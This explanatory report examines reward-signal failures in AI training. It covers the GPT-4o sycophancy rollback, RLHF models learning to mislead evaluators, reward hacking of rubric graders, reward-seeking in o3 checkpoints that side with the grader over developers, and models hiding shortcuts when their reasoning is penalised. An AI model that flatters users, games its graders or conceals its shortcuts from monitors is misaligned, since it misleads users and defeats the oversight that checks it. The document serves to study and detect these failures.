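Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the total reward for a correction is 0.4 points higher than for a flattering answer. One change adds a signal that favours flattery by 0.3 points, and another reduces the correction's lead by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the correction ahead, by 0.10 or 0.25 points. Together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour flattery.

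OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new model's behaviour before the release:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

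The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. If training on users' ratings had made the model better at pleasing users, the trial's results would have been positive. The expert testers were the only judges in the table whose approval did not closely resemble a training target.

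By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began returning to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that removed the signal but kept the other changes. Part of the problem also predated the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March the company's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The update probably strengthened an existing tendency, so the rollback would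 not have removed it.

### New launch checks and later results

OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and consider an early phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. These changes give less quantifiable evidence a formal role, but someone still has to decide how many testers must have concerns before a launch is blocked.

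OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the main model were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

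The improvement on real traffic is the better evidence, because nobody had chosen those conversations in advance. But it's unclear from the card whether the same method scored answers in training and in the tests. If so, some of the gain could come from answers that score well but that a person would still find flattering. The figures are also relative, so they don't show how common sycophancy was to begin with.

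Users soon complained that GPT-5 was too formal. A forum thread, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that it was making the model warmer, with touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI was still adjusting the model's personality to please users, but it now measured sycophancy separately. In October 2025, OpenAI published an addendum to the system card with new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental-health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

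In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found users who thought the flattery was as bad as ever. The reporter's own tests suggested otherwise, but five tests are too few to settle the matter.

### Does training teach models to mislead their raters?

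The GPT-4o update pleased users in a way that became obvious within days. It would be more worrying if training made a model's errors harder to notice, so that even careful raters approved of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened in an ordinary training set-up.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had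 too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, in imitation of their evaluators, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

The researchers then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Readers had the passage and three minutes, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they judged correct, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong:

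| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's headline increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, which come from the top and bottom rows, are therefore in percentage points. The models barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

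Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Readers found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. That comparison suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, but it does not show whether the flaw resembled those in ordinary training.

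### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Carroll also co-wrote the study of simulated users. The three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment as evidence of how strong that incentive is in standard training.

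The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not give the model being trained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right and could reward little besides a plausible argument.

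Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

They also ran a version that kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But the reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. Since the text was missing here too, the newer model or the new prompts must have played some part in removing that pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the critics' statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for it. The test also defines misbehaviour narrowly, because a model that earns more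 reward while its accuracy stays at chance is still being rewarded for something other than accuracy.

### The reply and what the rerun left out

The original team replied that the reward model's limits were deliberate. Real raters can't check a long article for every answer, and earlier research on supervising models had also used judges who could not see the whole text. The team had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. It added that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full-length texts.

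The point about raters is reasonable. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so even the evaluators in the study could read only a fraction of it in three minutes. But Chandna and colleagues note that the paper never mentions the missing text, and that judges in the earlier research had help, such as a tool that verified quotations. A shortage of raters' time also doesn't explain why the model being trained saw so little of the story. A developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the material it needs to find them. The experiment is better described as a test of training under severely limited information than of standard practice.

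In their rerun, the critics didn't repeat the human study, so they have not measured whether people would approve more wrong answers from the corrected model. That model could have become both more accurate and more convincing when wrong. The critics also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, even though that reward model also lacked the story.

The programming result is the least affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they did not test it. The reward depended on running the program, so it contained some information about correctness. However, it came from two automatic tests rather than people's ratings, so the result is indirect evidence about human feedback. In *Position*, which Fluri co-wrote, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues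 (2026) argue more generally that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

The 24-point rise is therefore a poor estimate of how ordinary RLHF affects raters. But the experiment and the critics' explanation both still support the narrower conclusion that if a judge can't see the evidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, training on its approval rewards persuasion and does little to reward accuracy.

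Before training anything, a team can check for this by giving the reward model pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, with equally polished arguments. The model should pick the right answer clearly more than half the time. If it doesn't, the team should give it the source material or find another judge. Human raters need the same test, under the time limits they will have when rating.

After training, the team can use Wen and colleagues' measure. Raters judge the old and new versions' answers to questions that both got wrong, and the team compares the share they approve from each version. About 65 answers from each version give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 41% to 51% with the same probability takes about 390 from each.

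## Training on a model grader's score

People can't rate every answer a model writes during reinforcement learning, so many teams use a model grader's rubric score as the reward. This score can be misleading if the grader gives credit an answer hasn't earned, or if the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two failures separately.

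### One grader for training, three for checking

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the results with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used as the reward. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92% in both subjects.

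Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 prompts that it had not trained on. They looked at newly credited criteria, which the training grader had marked as unmet at the previous check and now marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = points newly credited but rejected by all three panel members / all points newly credited

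If a model gains credit for criteria worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects the credit for 80 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria on which the panel splits.

| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
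| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The increases are more informative than the levels, because the figure was already 39% at the first check, when the model had barely begun to adapt. Some of the increase could come from real improvement tapering off, since the grader's ordinary mistakes would then make up a larger share of the new credit. But GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and a constant rate of mistakes wouldn't cause that. Larger versions of the model (14 and 32 billion parameters) also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points.

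Training on the weak grader's score improved the model, though it later lost some of the gain. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then slipped to 36.0% by step 450. On HealthBench, the model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and ended at 27.7%. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain according to the paper's table, although the text gives a quarter. With the strong grader, the model reached 31.9% on HealthBench and ended at 31.6%.

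The panel is only a stand-in for expert judgment. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The strong training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro F1 score of 0.80, in line with the panel members' 0.79 to 0.81. The weak one, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. Even a gap of about five points in a validation test can therefore matter a great deal once a model trains against the grader.

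Each panel member also agreed with the majority vote of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, which seems high for graders that match experts only moderately well. The graders may share mistakes, although the comparisons with each other and with experts used different answers and measures. The researchers ran each setting only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

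### How the graders gave too much credit

Across the four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described why the training grader had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The haemophilia question from HealthBench can illustrate them:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for a dose and a reason for it, and the grader accepts an answer that gives only the dose.
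- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The answer calls the patient critically ill, and the grader credits it with telling the clinician to call for help.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer discusses clotting factor in general, and the grader credits it with giving specific doses.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. A team can therefore test for all three before training starts by writing answers that almost meet a criterion and checking whether the grader fails them. Instructions alone are not enough, because the graders in this study made these mistakes even though the grading prompt told them to fail an answer if any required part was missing. Splitting a criterion that requires two things into two criteria prevents the first mistake.

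### When the rubric leaves things out

A more accurate grader doesn't help with qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

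The ratings that the judges gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. The researchers attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than every way it could be wrong, vague or long-winded.

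Training raised the model's share of inclusion points from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points to its score. Its share of the other points fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, but this lowered the score by only 0.2 because those points carry little weight. The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, where the model's share of points rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away. The longer answers contained more false claims, but satisfying more inclusion criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of false claims (a correlation of −0.008). The model may have made more mistakes because it made more claims.

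The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either. Its prompt included conciseness as a criterion and an instruction to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer. That instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it describes the trained model's main fault. It therefore probably increased the 78.4% figure, which makes the direction of the result more convincing than its size.

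The model trained with the strong grader scored higher on HealthBench than the untrained model, but judges without a rubric rated its answers to HealthBench questions slightly lower (4.41 against 4.64). HealthBench's own rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on inclusion, so a higher score doesn't rule out the second failure.

### What to plot

The training grader's own score rises in both failures, so a team needs other measurements. Before training, it can set aside about 300 prompts, save the untrained model's answers to them, and choose at least one outside grader that will never supply the reward. During training, it can plot the following:

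| What to plot | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader's score and outside grader's score on the same answers | The first keeps rising after the second has stopped | Gaps in the rubric and errors that both graders share |
| Exploitation rate | It climbs over several checks | The same |
| Win rate against the untrained model, judged without the rubric | It falls while the rubric score rises | The judge's own biases |
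| Answer length and the share of answers that reach the length limit | They grow without a gain in the outside score | False claims in answers of normal length |
| Log-probability gap | It stops closing | Gaps in the rubric |

The log-probability gap is a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues calculate without any outside grader. They put the rubric in the prompt and have the model being trained write ten answers to each request. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

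gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

The gap is normally negative because the model is more likely to write such an answer when it can read the rubric. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the criteria without reading them. This works because answers written with the rubric are a good target. Even the untrained medical model scored 75% with the panel when it could read the criteria, about twice the score that training achieved without them.

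In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. In a comparison of three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's highest score. But the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it doesn't measure what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing to the end, even though judges without the rubric disliked the resulting answers.

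Checks need to be frequent because exploitation can spread quickly. In five of the six runs where a planted bias took hold, Wang and colleagues found that the quirk's incidence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. A check every 20 to 25 steps is affordable. In the medical runs, the training grader scored about a million answers (16 answers to each of 12,519 prompts, on each of five passes). Grading 300 answers at each of 19 checks takes 5,700 calls with one outside grader or 17,100 with a panel of three. If an outside call costs 20 times as much as a call to the training grader, one outside grader adds about 11% to the grading bill and a panel adds about a third.

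### When to stop and when to bring in people

A single drop in the outside score isn't a good reason to stop training. In the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score fell from 37.9% at step 250 to 36.9% at step 300, then recovered to 37.9% at step 350 before it fell for good. A reasonable rule is to stop if the outside score has not clearly improved for 100 steps while the training score has kept rising, and return to the version with the best outside score.

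The win rate without the rubric needs its own limit, because the outside score may never fall if the rubric is flawed. If the two models are equally good, a win rate below about 44% in 300 comparisons is unlikely. The medical model trained with the strong grader would have easily failed this test. Setting both limits before training leaves less to argue about when the evidence conflicts, as it did before the GPT-4o update.

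People should become involved at three points:

1. When the exploitation rate rises, experts can check about 100 of the criteria that the outside graders rejected. If they side with the outside graders on 80 of them, an exploitation rate of 65% is really closer to 52%, plus whatever the outside graders missed.
2. When judges with and without the rubric disagree, experts can compare the trained and untrained models' answers blind, with enough time and evidence to check facts.
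3. Before the team accepts the final model, experts should make this comparison even if no warning has appeared, because all the plotted judgments come from models.

Someone also has to read the answers, because a team can only plot shortcuts it has thought of. Wang and colleagues built an agent to help with the reading. It received the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from each training step, but was not told about the planted bias. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut might be, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began.

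The best version of the agent found the shortcut in all six runs and dated its onset to within 20 steps on average, though one estimate was off by 82 steps. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined the model's reasoning one step at a time, missed three of the six. Self-praise in an answer may look normal unless it is compared with earlier answers, which had none. All six runs contained a planted shortcut that the model had learned, so these results don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

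Shortcuts can also take hold after a run has seemed free of them at first. They did so at different points between step 68 and step 478. Shortcuts that often appeared in good answers from the start took hold early, because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took hold last.

### Making the rubric harder to exploit

Monitoring can identify when to stop, but a team may also be able to slow the exploitation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the grader and checked them every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics in the ordinary way, Sonnet's score on a hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same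 answers kept rising, to 72%. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall with reward models.

A constant bias in either grader couldn't make the two scores diverge, but the researchers acknowledge that Sonnet's errors might have changed as the model's style changed. There is other evidence that the model was getting worse. Late in the science run, every answer reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

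Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each training step. The training method compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so it scores all 16 on the same remaining criteria. A template that satisfies "well organised" then earns its reward only on the steps that include that criterion, whereas a generally better answer does well whichever criteria remain. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

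| Criteria ignored | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The peaks are close together, so a team that stops at the right time would gain little from dropout. It is more useful to a team that can't run an outside grader often enough to find the peak. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria ignored, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Each condition had only one run, so the one- and two-point differences in medicine could be chance, but the gains in science are more convincing.

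Ignoring 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse, possibly because those were the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

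Dropout can't fill gaps in a rubric, because it only removes criteria. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) looks for the gaps before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a second confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. A model still decides what counts as a defect, so experts should check a sample of the revised rubrics for further gaps.

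### Models that aim for the grader's approval

A model can exploit a grader's mistakes without any concept of a grader. It may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and pursue that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

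The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

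They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 points to 78. In both conditions, the late version tended to do what it believed the grader wanted, against what OpenAI's leadership said it wanted. The researchers also tested harmless preferences about coding style on 14 coding evaluations. The model sided with the grader over users or developers more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. In a separate test, the mean effect of beliefs about the grader was 33 points for the open model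 gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version trained to exploit its grader.

These are unreleased versions of an older model, so the results don't show how often the finished o3 behaved this way. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the honesty test compared only two points in training. The documents also described a grader for tasks with checkable answers, so this is evidence about automated graders in general, and reward-seeking might develop differently under a rubric. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

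Reward-seeking would weaken most of the checks above. A model that tries to please whichever grader it expects could also do well with an outside panel, but behave differently when it expects no grader. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants isn't a reliable test, because models sometimes recognise the conflict as a test and choose the answer that looks aligned. This is why Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model instead.

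### Keeping penalties away from written reasoning

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are aiming for the grader's approval, and penalising them for it may lead them to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

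If the last two figures describe the same shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

It is unclear from the passage Cheng quotes whether a model grader or a fixed rule applied the penalty, so the case is evidence about rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, not about model graders in particular. The same risk seems likely whenever a model grader reads the reasoning and its score becomes the reward, because the model can improve its score by not mentioning the shortcut.

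A team can avoid this by showing the training grader only the final answer. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its verdicts never affect the reward. The team should also check the answers for shortcuts, because a search for hacking terms in Google's run would have suggested a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse.
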